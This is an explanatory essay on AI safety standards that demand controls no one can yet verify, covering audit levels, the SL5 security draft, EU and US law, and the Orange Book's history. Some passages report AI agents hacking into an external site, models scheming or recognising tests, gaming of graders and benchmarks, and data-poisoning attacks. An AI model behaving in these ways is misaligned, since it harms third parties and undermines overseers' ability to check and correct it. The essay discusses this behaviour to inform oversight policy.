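# Should AI safety standards require controls that no one yet knows how to verify?

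## What does it mean to require a control that no one can yet verify?

AI safety standards set out what AI developers should do to keep their systems from causing harm. Governments, standards bodies, industry groups and AI companies write them, and much of the recent work concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Some standards require protections that no one can yet build, or results that no outsider can yet check. Supporters hope these requirements will push people to develop the missing tools, while critics expect companies to produce paperwork instead.

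Computer security had the same dispute decades earlier. In the 1980s the US Department of Defense published the Orange Book, which set criteria for grading the security of computer systems. Two later schemes were the Common Criteria, an international scheme for grading the security of IT products, and FIPS 140, a US government standard for the components that encrypt data. These schemes have been running, or have been defunct, long enough for people to compare both expectations with what happened.

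### How a standard works

A control is a technical or organisational measure that reduces a risk. For example, a company that wants to stop thieves from copying the weights of a large AI model, the numbers that make up the trained model, might set up its servers so that two employees must approve before anyone copies the file. A standards committee can make this control a requirement by writing that the developer "shall" obtain two approvals. A company that doesn't meet the requirement may not claim to conform to the standard. If the committee writes "should" instead, the control is only a recommendation, and a company can ignore it and still conform.

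The company, a customer or an independent body must then check whether the requirement is met. A person or laboratory that examines products is called an evaluator, and one that examines organisations is usually called an auditor. Here the auditor might try to copy the file with a single approval and see whether the server blocks the attempt. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publish international technical standards, call this conformity assessment. Their draft guide for standards writers, *Conformity assessment* (2024), defines it as a "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". If the demonstration succeeds, the company may receive a certificate. Accreditation is a further step in which another body vouches for the examiners' competence and impartiality.

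A buyer can't rely much on a certificate without knowing how thoroughly the auditor checked. One auditor might only read the company's written policy, while another might hire a team to attempt a theft. Both could report that the control is in place, but their reports would give different levels of assurance, the justified confidence that a control works as claimed. Many schemes therefore grade their examinations by assurance level, with the most thorough at the top. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a similar set of AI Assurance Levels for independent audits of leading AI companies. The paper points to other industries, where reviewers give either "limited" or "reasonable" assurance, and argues that stating the level lets readers see which assumptions remain untested.

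Most standards start out voluntary and become binding when somebody with power over a market requires them. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2009) describes how this happens. A regulator can demand a certificate from a recognised independent body before a product enters the market, and a purchasing organisation can refuse suppliers whose management systems have no certificate. If no one can meet a requirement, companies can decline to try while the standard is voluntary. Once a regulator makes the requirement a condition of sale, either the product stays off the market or somebody has to accept less than the clause calls for.

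### The ISO/IEC rule

A requirement is verifiable when an independent examiner can use a known method to establish whether a company has met it. ISO and IEC set drafting rules for their committees in Part 2 of their Directives, now in its ninth edition (ISO/IEC, 2021). Clause 3.3.3 defines a requirement in terms of objectively verifiable criteria, and clause 5.5 allows committees to include only requirements that meet this condition. For example, a committee could require that a lock withstand a stated force for one minute, but not that it be "sufficiently strong", because two inspectors could disagree about that and have no way to settle it.

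Under the same clause, a committee may not specify how reliable a product must be if no test can confirm the figure in a reasonably short time.

The rule matters because different examiners should reach comparable and reproducible results, and the 2009 ISO/IEC guide asked drafters for enough detail to make that happen. One practical way to check a clause is to give it, with the same product, to two laboratories that do not talk to each other. Without an agreed method, each laboratory has to invent its own, and different verdicts may then reflect the laboratories rather than the product.

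The 2021 text still appears to be the current one. ISO and IEC rewrote Part 1 of the Directives, which covers committee procedure, in 2026, but the new version leaves the drafting rules to Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2026). Extracts from the new Part 1 in a presentation by the Japanese standards organisations still cite "Part 2:2021" (JISC/JSA, 2026). One of the procedural changes limits how long a committee can wait for a test. From October 2026, every project must reach approval within 36 months or lapse automatically, though international standards can get one extension of up to 12 months, according to a notice ISO sent its committees (ISO, 2026). A committee that wanted to write a requirement before anyone had invented the test would therefore have at most four years from the formal start of the project.

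In February 2026, ISO and IEC also published a second edition of their drafting guide, *Conformity assessment* (2026). The first edition separated requirements for the thing being examined from requirements for the system of examination, and it allowed test methods to be included with the first group. The new edition sorts provisions into three kinds: requirements, specific methods for a single activity such as a test, and rules for running a whole scheme. Because methods now have their own category, drafters can more easily spot a requirement that has no method. Such a requirement is immature, meaning that the control, the method of checking it, or both do not yet exist in usable form.

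However, the ISO/IEC guide's definitions do not forbid this gap. Its 2024 draft defines a specified requirement as a "need or expectation that is stated", which can be detailed or general. An expectation that nobody can check fits that definition. The draft also counts a document as normative even if it contains only one of the three kinds of provision. A legislature could therefore issue requirements today and leave the methods to someone else without contradicting the guide's definitions, although this would be hard to reconcile with the principle of comparable results.

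An ISO or IEC standard, then, may not require an AI safety control that no one can verify. (ISO does publish a lighter kind of document, the Technical Specification, for subjects that are still developing.) But in the 2026 guide, ISO and IEC describe Part 2 of the Directives as mandatory for their own standards developers, and mention the Directives to other readers only as a source of useful information. The rule therefore doesn't stop legislators, regulators, defence ministries or AI companies that write their own safety policies from requiring such controls.

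The rule may also be a poor fit for AI. ISO/IEC conceded in 2009 that their advice on writing requirements might look biased towards tangible products, but asked drafters to apply it to processes, systems and organisations anyway. A standard for circuit breakers probably loses little by leaving out whatever nobody can measure. But some of the things that worry people most about frontier AI are things nobody can measure well, such as whether a model will pursue aims its developer never intended. Drafters who kept strictly to clause 5.5 would have to leave these out, or replace them with something measurable that may not track them.

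### What exactly is missing

"No one can verify it" covers three situations, and the remedy is different in each.

Sometimes a standard requires a control that no one yet knows how to build. For example, it might require a chatbot to refuse every request for help with a biological weapon, however the user words it. Developers can train a model to refuse most such requests, but nobody has shown how to build one that refuses all of them, so developers would have to invent a way to comply. Examiners can prove that a model fails by finding one request that gets through, but they cannot prove that it passes, because the number of possible wordings is practically unlimited.

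In other cases developers can build the control but no test for it exists, so a developer could fully meet the requirement and have no way to show it. For example, a developer may train a model to be truthful about its own aims, and the training may even work. But when an examiner questions the model, an honest model and one that has merely learned which answers examiners like will both give reassuring answers. Asking ten times as many similar questions does not separate them. The examiner needs another kind of evidence, perhaps from a reliable way of reading the model's internal workings, and getting it is a problem of measurement science more than of engineering.

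Or the test exists and is impractical: too slow, too expensive, or dependent on skills that very few examiners have. Reliability figures show how this comes about. Suppose a product fails at random, at a constant rate of λ failures per hour. The chance of seeing no failure in *t* hours is then e^(−λt). An examiner who wants 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ needs a failure-free run long enough to bring that chance down to 5%, which gives

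t = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ.

Testing a claim of less than one failure per million hours takes three million hours of operation, which a thousand units running side by side can complete in 125 days. For a claim of less than one failure per *billion* hours, the same thousand units need about 340 years. The method hasn't changed, but it is of no use for the second claim, and the ISO/IEC ban on untestable reliability figures is meant to prevent such claims.

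The same arithmetic applies to AI if we count conversations instead of hours. A developer who promises fewer than one dangerous answer per ten million conversations would need about 30 million conversations without a dangerous answer. An expert who spent one minute reading each would need 500,000 hours, or around 250 working years. Software could read them much faster, but then someone would have to verify the software. The conversations would also have to resemble what real users type, including malicious users, and that assumption may be less reliable than anything in the formula.

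The boundaries between these problems can move. Cheaper computing or more trained examiners can make an impractical test routine, so money alone may be enough to solve that problem. Money is much less likely to produce a missing test, because nobody knows what would need to be funded. A single clause can also have several of these problems at once. For example, even if somebody built the perfectly refusing chatbot, examiners would have no way to confirm it.

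### Two hypotheses about what happens next

People who favour immature requirements usually have in mind a technology-forcing rule, which demands a result that existing technology cannot yet deliver. Their argument is roughly that toolmakers do not invest in products such as better methods of proving software correct because too few customers will pay for them. In their view, a published requirement changes this, especially if a large buyer such as a government backs it. Toolmakers expect customers and build the tools, vendors learn to use them, costs fall, and after some years ordinary products benefit as well. Supporters therefore consider it a mistake to wait until a requirement is verifiable, because nobody will develop a way to verify it until it is required.

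The opposing hypothesis is that such requirements lead to box-ticking, in which companies produce the required evidence without achieving the rule's purpose. An evaluator must still reach a verdict on a clause that has no test, so the vendor supplies documents for the evaluator to examine. The resulting certificate looks the same as one based on a real test. Buyers may then be worse off than with no certificate, because they trust a product they would otherwise have treated with care.

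The two hypotheses lead to different expectations about things that historians of a scheme can look up.

| Evidence | If the requirement spurs tools | If it leads to box-ticking |
|---|---|---|
| New tools | Toolmakers build new methods of design or testing, and developers outside the scheme adopt them | New software mostly helps vendors to assemble evidence |
| Products certified | Few at first, then more as tools bring the cost down | Numbers may grow, but the examinations get no more revealing |
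| Buyers | Some pay extra for certified products without any obligation | They buy where a rule obliges them, and ask only whether the certificate exists |
| Flaws found | Evaluators find faults in the product itself, and outsiders later find fewer than in comparable products | Evaluators mostly find faults in the paperwork, and outsiders later find as many flaws as anywhere else |
| Documents | Engineers write specifications early and use them in their own work | Vendors write them after the product is finished, and only evaluators read them |

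These signs are all hard to interpret. The number of certified products is probably the hardest, since a high count fits both the forcing hypothesis and box-ticking. A count near zero fits neither very well. It would suggest that vendors saw the requirement and decided not to seek certification, which is a failure for the forcing hypothesis but isn't box-ticking.

*Frontier AI Auditing* notes that auditors and AI companies work together during an audit, and that the company may fix problems before anyone publishes the results. The published record can therefore understate what an examination achieved. Flaws found later can also mislead, because a certified product often guards something valuable and so attracts more attackers than its uncertified rival.

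New verification tools might have been developed even without the requirement. Dates help a little, because a tool that existed before the requirement can't have resulted from it. Funding records help more, particularly if the body that wrote the requirement also paid for the research, although in that case the funding alone may have led to the tool.

Both hypotheses can be true of the same scheme. A requirement might lead, after twenty years, to a tool that many developers use, and in the meantime to many certificates that no buyer should have relied on. How to weigh the benefit against the harm depends on how long the tool took to arrive and what people trusted the certified products to protect.

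## Which AI rules and proposals already ask for more than anyone can check?

Requirements that no one yet knows how to verify already appear in AI laws, a draft security standard and proposals from AI companies. The strictest are voluntary, and most come with an admission that nobody can meet them yet. The laws are vaguer. They require developers to assess and reduce risks but often don't specify how to measure the result.

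### Four levels of audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* describes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) and estimates when auditors could start using each one. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, used to lead policy research at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent audits.

| Level | Time and cost | What auditors can see | What they can find | What they would miss | Ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
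| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of one system, from the outside, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documentation | Abilities that take skill to draw out; anything the company hides | Now |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, samples of training logs, staff interviews, the system without its safeguards | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; secret training runs | Early to mid-2026 |
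| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and training data, and internal messages about safety | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records from the hardware and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including quite small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Possibly late 2027 |

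The costs are loose guesses, and the last two dates assume that somebody starts investing heavily soon.

Auditors take less on trust at each level. At AAL-1, they largely believe what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they rerun a sample of the company's own tests and use statistical signatures to confirm that the model they examined is the one customers get. AAL-3 introduces compute accounting, in which auditors add up the work done by the company's chips and compare it with the training runs the company has reported. A large unexplained difference could mean that the company has trained a model in secret. The paper concedes that compute accounting is technically challenging.

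At AAL-4, auditors no longer trust the records either. The chips must produce cryptographic proof of what software they run, auditors take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and several teams repeat the work independently. The paper says governments may eventually need this level of certainty to verify an AI agreement between the United States and China.

The paper's summary calls both AAL-3 and AAL-4 infeasible for now, while a later passage describes AAL-3 only as very difficult. The paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It also recommends that governments, philanthropists and companies fund research and pilots on the upper two levels. Those levels are therefore research targets that no company is asked to meet yet, and a company loses nothing by falling short of them.

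Even an AAL-3 audit could miss unknown weaknesses in the best available alignment techniques, according to the paper. These are the methods developers use to make a model pursue the aims they intend. An auditor with full access to an honest company could confirm that it had followed its procedures without knowing whether those procedures work.

### What auditors have tried since January

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and their risks, ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the risk that AI agents working inside these companies will act against their developers' intentions.

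In August, AVERI tried to solve a more practical problem, which is that an auditor who sends secret test questions to a company's model reveals them to the company. If the company instead hands over its weights, it risks losing them. AVERI and Google used a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read. Both sides approved the code in advance, and the encrypted questions and weights went in only after the hardware confirmed that it was running that code. Only AVERI could decrypt the answers.

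*Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes the limits of this pilot. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was the cheapest in its family and fitted on a single chip. AVERI had to accept some Google code that it could not inspect, and it relied on Google's own services to verify the enclave. AVERI gave its findings to Google in confidence, so the public learned that the method works but not how the model scored. Encryption added less than 5% to the computing cost. Most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review.

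The pilot's questions were the kind an AAL-1 auditor would ask. The new part was the hardware proof, which an AAL-4 audit would need across a whole data centre. The proposed next step is a cluster of several machines.

Companies still decide what auditors may look at. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Three METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident and reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts. But OpenAI and METR had agreed that the investigation would not cover how the behaviour arose during training. An AAL-3 auditor would have had the authority to investigate that.

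Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, had asked for this kind of access in July. Apollo argues that a model may begin to scheme halfway through training and learn to hide it by the end, so outsiders should also examine unfinished versions and the training data. In its experiment on versions of OpenAI's o3 model, a late version followed the grader's preferences over the developer's 87% of the time in one scenario, compared with 40% for an earlier version. Outsiders can already make comparisons like this if a developer allows it, so the main obstacle is getting permission.

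### What METR could confirm at Anthropic

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how far outsiders can check a company's safety claims today. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from very low in February. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) splits the argument into numbered claims, which makes it easier to examine. Two of these claims are that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects all their behaviour without Anthropic noticing.

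In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if it existed. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples left out of the public version.

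METR's agreement therefore rests mostly on what the models can do, which examiners can test reasonably well. If a model fails a hard task after experts have tried many ways to help it succeed, it probably can't do the task. What a model *would* do is much harder to test, because it may behave well only when it recognises a test. Anthropic's own list of limitations includes the possibility that its models recognise tests more often than it believes. As models become more capable, the evidence about what they can do will stop being reassuring, and the conclusion will have to rest on the weaker evidence about what they would do.

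The October review was light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages, though it did neither. According to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic now plans to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

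Deeper access has helped less than one might expect. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. METR also found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to put it together.

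A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk was low but said it was plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. An examiner asked to certify that a model was below that threshold could not have given a clear yes or no, even after seeing the private data.

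Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" may be premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment benchmarks may only mean that training taught the model to game them. Companies also rarely make standardised claims that an auditor could prove or disprove.

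Some failures can be detected without any new science. In the same risk report, Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to block dangerous answers about bioweapons had been off for 133 million chats with contractors, The Next Web reported. They were off for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. An AAL-2 audit might well have found the problem if its sample had included the contractors' system. If a standard requires its few qualified auditors to work on unsolved problems, more mistakes like this could go undiscovered.

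### A security standard for threats that companies cannot yet stop

The most detailed set of immature requirements so far is meant to prevent the theft of AI models. In 2024, RAND, a US research organisation, defined five levels of security for model weights. The highest, Security Level 5 (SL5), should plausibly stop the top-priority operations of the world's most capable hackers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in March as version 0.1, is a first draft of requirements for this level.

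The SL5 Task Force's draft assumes an attack comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. The non-profit group says on its page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that AI companies' current best practice does not reach this level of security.

The draft adds to an existing US government catalogue of security controls, and several of the additions depart sharply from how AI companies work. For example, it would keep the weights in a "weight enclave", a set of machines in a single building with no connection to the internet. Hardware would limit how much data can leave the enclave. Model weights are enormous, while the answers a model writes are small, so a slow enough connection lets the answers out and makes stealing the weights impractical. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes and the connection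 carries one megabit per second. A thief who took over the whole connection would need

(2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits) ÷ 10⁶ bits per second = 1.6 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about 185 days. (The draft sets no figures. Each company would choose its own limit.)

An inspector can check such a limit with ordinary equipment, but it would be hard for companies to comply with. They often want to train one model across several sites, which means moving large amounts of data between them. Under the draft, they would have to carry any data above the limit on encrypted disks, and the draft acknowledges that this may make such training infeasible.

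Other requirements depend on products that nobody sells yet. The draft calls for AI chips that protect a model even when an attacker controls the rest of the computer or has physical access to the chip. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still rely on the computer's main processor for part of this protection, and chip makers do not design their commercial products to withstand physical attacks. Some research designs look promising, but chip makers take years to develop new security features.

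The draft's requirements for incoming data most exceed what anyone can check. Because an attacker could hide instructions or corrupted examples in training data, companies must screen everything a model might read, including text, images, audio and code, and their detectors "must resist adversarial bypass attacks". The same clause calls reliable detection an open research problem, says that the best available defences are insufficient against sophisticated attackers, and tells companies to invest in research.

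As a fallback, new data has to wait in a separate area until it passes the screening. But under the detailed clauses, people review data only if the software flags it, fails to process it or classifies it as ambiguous. A poisoned file that the software failed to detect would pass without human review.

Thiergart and colleagues list detection among their three main open questions. The others are whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without a government's help, and whether any long-distance connection can be made secure against a hostile state. The draft requires long-distance connections to use at least two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers and each certified under FIPS 140, so part of SL5 depends on how much assurance that certification provides.

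The draft's main argument for acting now is that secure buildings, new chips and trained guards take years to arrange, so a company that waits for an emergency cannot add them afterwards. The draft therefore concentrates on whatever takes longest. The task force wants AI companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to put it in place within six months of deciding to.

Unlike the technology-forcing argument, which is that demand creates tools, the lead-time argument would hold even if every tool already existed, because construction would still take years. It is most convincing for buildings and chips, where engineers already know roughly what they need. It applies much less to detection, because starting research early allows more time for a breakthrough but doesn't guarantee one by any given date.

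The timetable may also be too slow. One of the draft's primary use cases is an AI company close to fully automating its own research, and the task force expects that automation to arrive before SL5 security if nothing changes. METR's doubts about Anthropic's early warning threshold suggest that companies could need SL5 security well before 2028.

### What European and American laws require

The SL5 draft and AAL-3 audits are voluntary, but the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. Commission guidelines say that this work "must be carried out continuously for each model throughout its entire lifecycle". Under the Act's timetable, the duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026.

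Signing the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is one voluntary way for companies to show that they comply. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers' safety frameworks, quotes the Code's central promise: "Signatories commit to adopting a state-of-the-art Safety and Security Framework". The Code defines state-of-the-art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". An examiner can compare a company with best practice by looking at what other companies do, but to judge whether it goes beyond best practice, the examiner has to decide which new ideas work, and there is no agreed test for that.

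METR found this requirement hard to meet even in a written template. It did not believe its template was state-of-the-art or would reduce risks to acceptable levels. It also warned that some of the template's risk tiers included no explanation of how to measure them.

The Code always requires analysis of four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation. These risks are not equally testable. For cyberattacks, METR's template sets a threshold that an examiner could apply. A model reaches it by solving half of the hacking challenges that take a typical expert eight hours. For loss of control, a developer has to judge whether a model tends to deceive people or seek power, and Cotra's objection applies fully to that judgment.

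California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has requirements that are easier to check. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". Anyone can see whether a company has published such a description. It is harder for outsiders to see whether the company follows its framework, but an auditor with access to staff and records could often find out. The law does not set a test for whether following the framework makes a catastrophe less likely.

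From January 2028, Illinois will also require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission a yearly independent compliance audit and publish a summary, according to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. The position in Europe is less clear. Signatories of the Code must give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time, and some people read the Act and the Code together as implying a need for independent auditors, Fortune (2026) reported.

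The Code is meant as a stopgap that developers may rely on under the Act until a harmonised standard replaces it. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and the original request, in 2023, covered high-risk uses of AI rather than general-purpose models. These bodies follow a modified version of the ISO/IEC drafting rules, which keeps the rule against requirements that nobody can verify. The standard that replaces the Code may therefore omit a promise to go beyond best practice.

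### Limits on how capable AI may become

In late November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. AI companies would agree on the limits together and would need adequate safeguards before building each more capable model, as Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

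The proposal needs two measurements: how capable a model is, and whether the safeguards are good enough. For capability, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a text of *N* tokens (words or parts of words) and gives a probability *p* to each token that actually comes next. Its loss is the average of −ln *p* over all the tokens:

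L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N), and perplexity = e^L.

A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as someone guessing among eight equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures even though they help competitors, because the need for shared safety measures seemed more urgent to him (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

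Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with his company's figures and some objections. He considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Companies measure it after the first stage of training, when a model has only learned to predict text. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks such as writing code and solving science problems, and it can become far more capable without changing the measured loss. He adds that companies could easily game the measure and that a limit based on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

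Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a rough estimate of how much progress a cap on perplexity would miss. It covers reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, scored on an index that combines many benchmarks. At a fixed perplexity, their scores still rose about 52% as fast as those of the best such models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov calls far from certain, the cap would slow progress by about half at most.

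An outsider would also have to confirm that a company has reported its best model. A published loss curve cannot show this. Compute accounting might, but it belongs to AAL-3, so the proposal depends on an audit that nobody can yet carry out.

Still, capability is easier to measure than the adequacy of safeguards. "Adequate safeguards" has no agreed meaning for models that exceed human ability, and METR could not confirm that Anthropic's present safeguards would be enough if the models' limited abilities did not also reduce the risk. Kaplan describes the condition for crossing a limit as a milestone in companies' ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. The companies would have to define that milestone before anyone could check whether they had reached it.

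### Which requirements are binding

The table sorts these requirements by who must meet them and by whether the missing piece is the control itself, a test for it, or a practical way to run the test.

| Requirement | Who must meet it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: assess and reduce systemic risks | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | A test, for loss of control; much less for cyberattacks |
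| EU Code: a state-of-the-art safety framework | Companies that sign | A test |
| SB 53: publish a safety framework and follow it | Large developers in California's scope | Little, unless one asks whether the framework reduces risk, for which there is no test |
| Illinois: yearly compliance audit | Developers above $500 million in revenue, from 2028 | Little for records and procedures; a test wherever the developer's duties lack one |
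| AAL-2 audit | Nobody | A practical way to do it widely, since it needs money, access and trained auditors |
| AAL-3 audit | Nobody | A practical way to do it, and a proven method for parts such as compute accounting |
| AAL-4 audit | Nobody | The verification tools, which nobody has yet built at this scale |
| SL5: limit on data leaving the enclave | Nobody | Nothing, but it may rule out training across several sites |
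| SL5: chips that resist physical attack | Nobody | The control |
| SL5: reliable screening of incoming data | Nobody | The control, and a test that could prove it works |
| OpenAI's capability limits | Nobody yet | A good measure of capability, and a test for "adequate" safeguards |

None of the binding rules clearly requires a control that nobody can build, but their less mature parts have no test for whether a control works, so companies could comply by ticking boxes. The EU Code is hard to classify as binding or voluntary because companies choose to sign it but then use it to show that they comply with a binding law. If the Commission accepts a framework as state-of-the-art without a way to test it, an untested promise will count as evidence of legal compliance.

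## What did the Orange Book's top class demand, and how was it examined?

In the early 1980s, three drafts of the Orange Book required a mathematical proof that a system's security code did what its specification said. Nobody had yet managed this for a real operating system, and the published version left the requirement out. Its highest class, A1, required a proof of the design instead, and even that could take years to examine.

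The book's official title is *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, and its nickname comes from the cover of the 1983 edition. In December 1985, the Department of Defense (1985) reissued it as a standard that its agencies had to use when evaluating systems for classified data.

### One computer, several clearances

The problem began in the 1960s with time-sharing, which first let many people use one computer at the same time. A military computer might hold top-secret files while some of its users had only a lower clearance, or none. In 1972, an expert panel told the US Air Force that no existing system could safely serve such a mixed group, and that the resulting inefficiencies were costing the Air Force $100 million a year. Teams of friendly attackers got past a system's controls every time they tried, as MacKenzie and Pottinger recount in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (1997).

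Vendors could patch the holes, but the next team of attackers found others. Roger Schell, the Air Force major who had commissioned the study, concluded that testing could never show that a system was secure, because a system may survive an attack only because the attackers didn't think of one that would work. If engineers could prove that a system followed a mathematical model of security, an evaluator would not have to think of every possible attack.

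David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that advises the US government, wrote the model that most people used. Every user and every running program has a clearance level *s* and a set of categories *S*, such as nuclear weapons data. Every file has a classification level *o* and a set of categories *O*. The system then allows access under two rules:

read only if s ≥ o and S ⊇ O

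write only if s ≤ o and S ⊆ O.

The first rule stops people from reading files above their clearance. The second protects against programs that can't be trusted. Suppose a general with top-secret clearance runs a calendar program in which an enemy has hidden extra code, known as a Trojan horse. The code runs with the general's clearance, so it can read top-secret files, but the second rule stops it from copying them into an unclassified file. This means nobody has to inspect the calendar program.

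The parts of the computer that enforce such rules make up its trusted computing base. In theory, everything else can be faulty or hostile without breaking the rules, so engineers wanted this base to be small enough to analyse completely.

### The ladder from D to A1

The Orange Book has seven classes. Each includes the requirements of the one below it. Evaluators also had to devise more attacks of their own for the higher divisions.

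| Class | What it adds | Minimum number of evaluators' own attack tests |
|---|---|---|
| D | Nothing: the system failed to reach a higher class | – |
| C1 | Users can keep others out of their files | 5 |
| C2 | Individual logins and a record of each user's actions | 5 |
| B1 | Classification labels and compulsory access rules for some users and files | 15 |
| B2 | Compulsory rules for everything, a formal security model and a search for hidden leaks | 15 |
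| B3 | A trusted computing base without any code that security doesn't need | 15 |
| A1 | A formal specification and a proof of the design | 25 |

A1 has no more security features than B3 and differs from it only in assurance.

The authors argued about whether to have a ladder at all. Some people at MITRE wanted each product's developer to choose, from lists of features and kinds of evidence, the requirements that evaluators would apply to it. Schell replied that procurement officers are experts in purchasing and could not compare technical options, so they needed a short ranked list. His side won, according to Marvin Schaefer, a co-author of the book, in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*

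### The class that the authors removed

The ladder grew out of *Proposed Technical Evaluation Criteria for Trusted Computer Systems* (Nibaldi, 1979), written at MITRE. Nibaldi's Level 4 required a design proof, and Level 5 extended the proof to the source code. At Level 6, evaluators would also analyse the machine instructions that the compiler produces from that code, and engineers would formally verify the security hardware. She wrote that this level offered confidence "only imaginable from today's technology" and that verification experts were unlikely to reach it in the 1980s.

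The first public draft of the Orange Book, in May 1982, dropped Level 6 but kept code proof as class A2. It listed existing or planned systems as examples for every class except A2, which was "well beyond" the state of the art. Class A1, which appeared to be "just at the state-of-the-art", had four candidates.

Steven Lipner, who reviewed the three drafts, writes in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* that all of them included class A2. It was removed in 1983. Schaefer explains that it made no sense to define a class that nobody could reach, since it would have to be redefined if code proof ever became practical.

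The Orange Book instead has a short section called "Beyond Class A1", which the Department of Defense described as a guide for future work. It outlines possible future measures, including proof of source code "where feasible", tests that software generates from the formal specification, checks on the compiler, and a rule that only people with security clearances should develop such a system. No vendor could pass or fail an evaluation under this section. It was a research target, like the two highest audit levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*.

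Some buyers missed the distinction. Schaefer recalls that at least one government contract demanded an A2 product so that it would not become obsolete.

The Orange Book's doubt that code proof would soon be practical was well founded. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, verified 35–40% of the core of a secure system and never finished. In 1980, seven years into work on the Provably Secure Operating System, its team suggested that "potentially" would be a better word than "provably".

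An estimate from 1987, too late to have influenced the decision, gives an idea of the scale. Based on a program of just over 4,000 lines, it put the output of a highly trained specialist at 2 to 6 verified lines per working day, and the number of such specialists at fewer than 200 (MacKenzie and Pottinger quote it). SCOMP, a secure computer made by Honeywell, had about 20,000 lines of trusted code. At that rate, one specialist working 250 days a year would have needed

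20,000 ÷ (6 × 250) ≈ 13 years at best, and 20,000 ÷ (2 × 250) = 40 years at worst.

A team of ten might have finished in one to four years if the work divided neatly and nobody changed the code in the meantime, but both assumptions are doubtful. So a method for proving code had worked on a small program, but nobody had a practical way to apply it to a whole system.

### How evaluators examined an A1 system

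The Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency (NSA), evaluated products for free. The National Computer Security Center's *Trusted Product Evaluation* (1988) describes the procedure. A vendor first sent a proposal, including evidence that somebody would buy the product. Evaluators then studied the design, mostly on paper, and a review board decided whether the product was ready. The vendor had to stop changing the product before the formal evaluation began. The Center then published a report and added the product to a public list.

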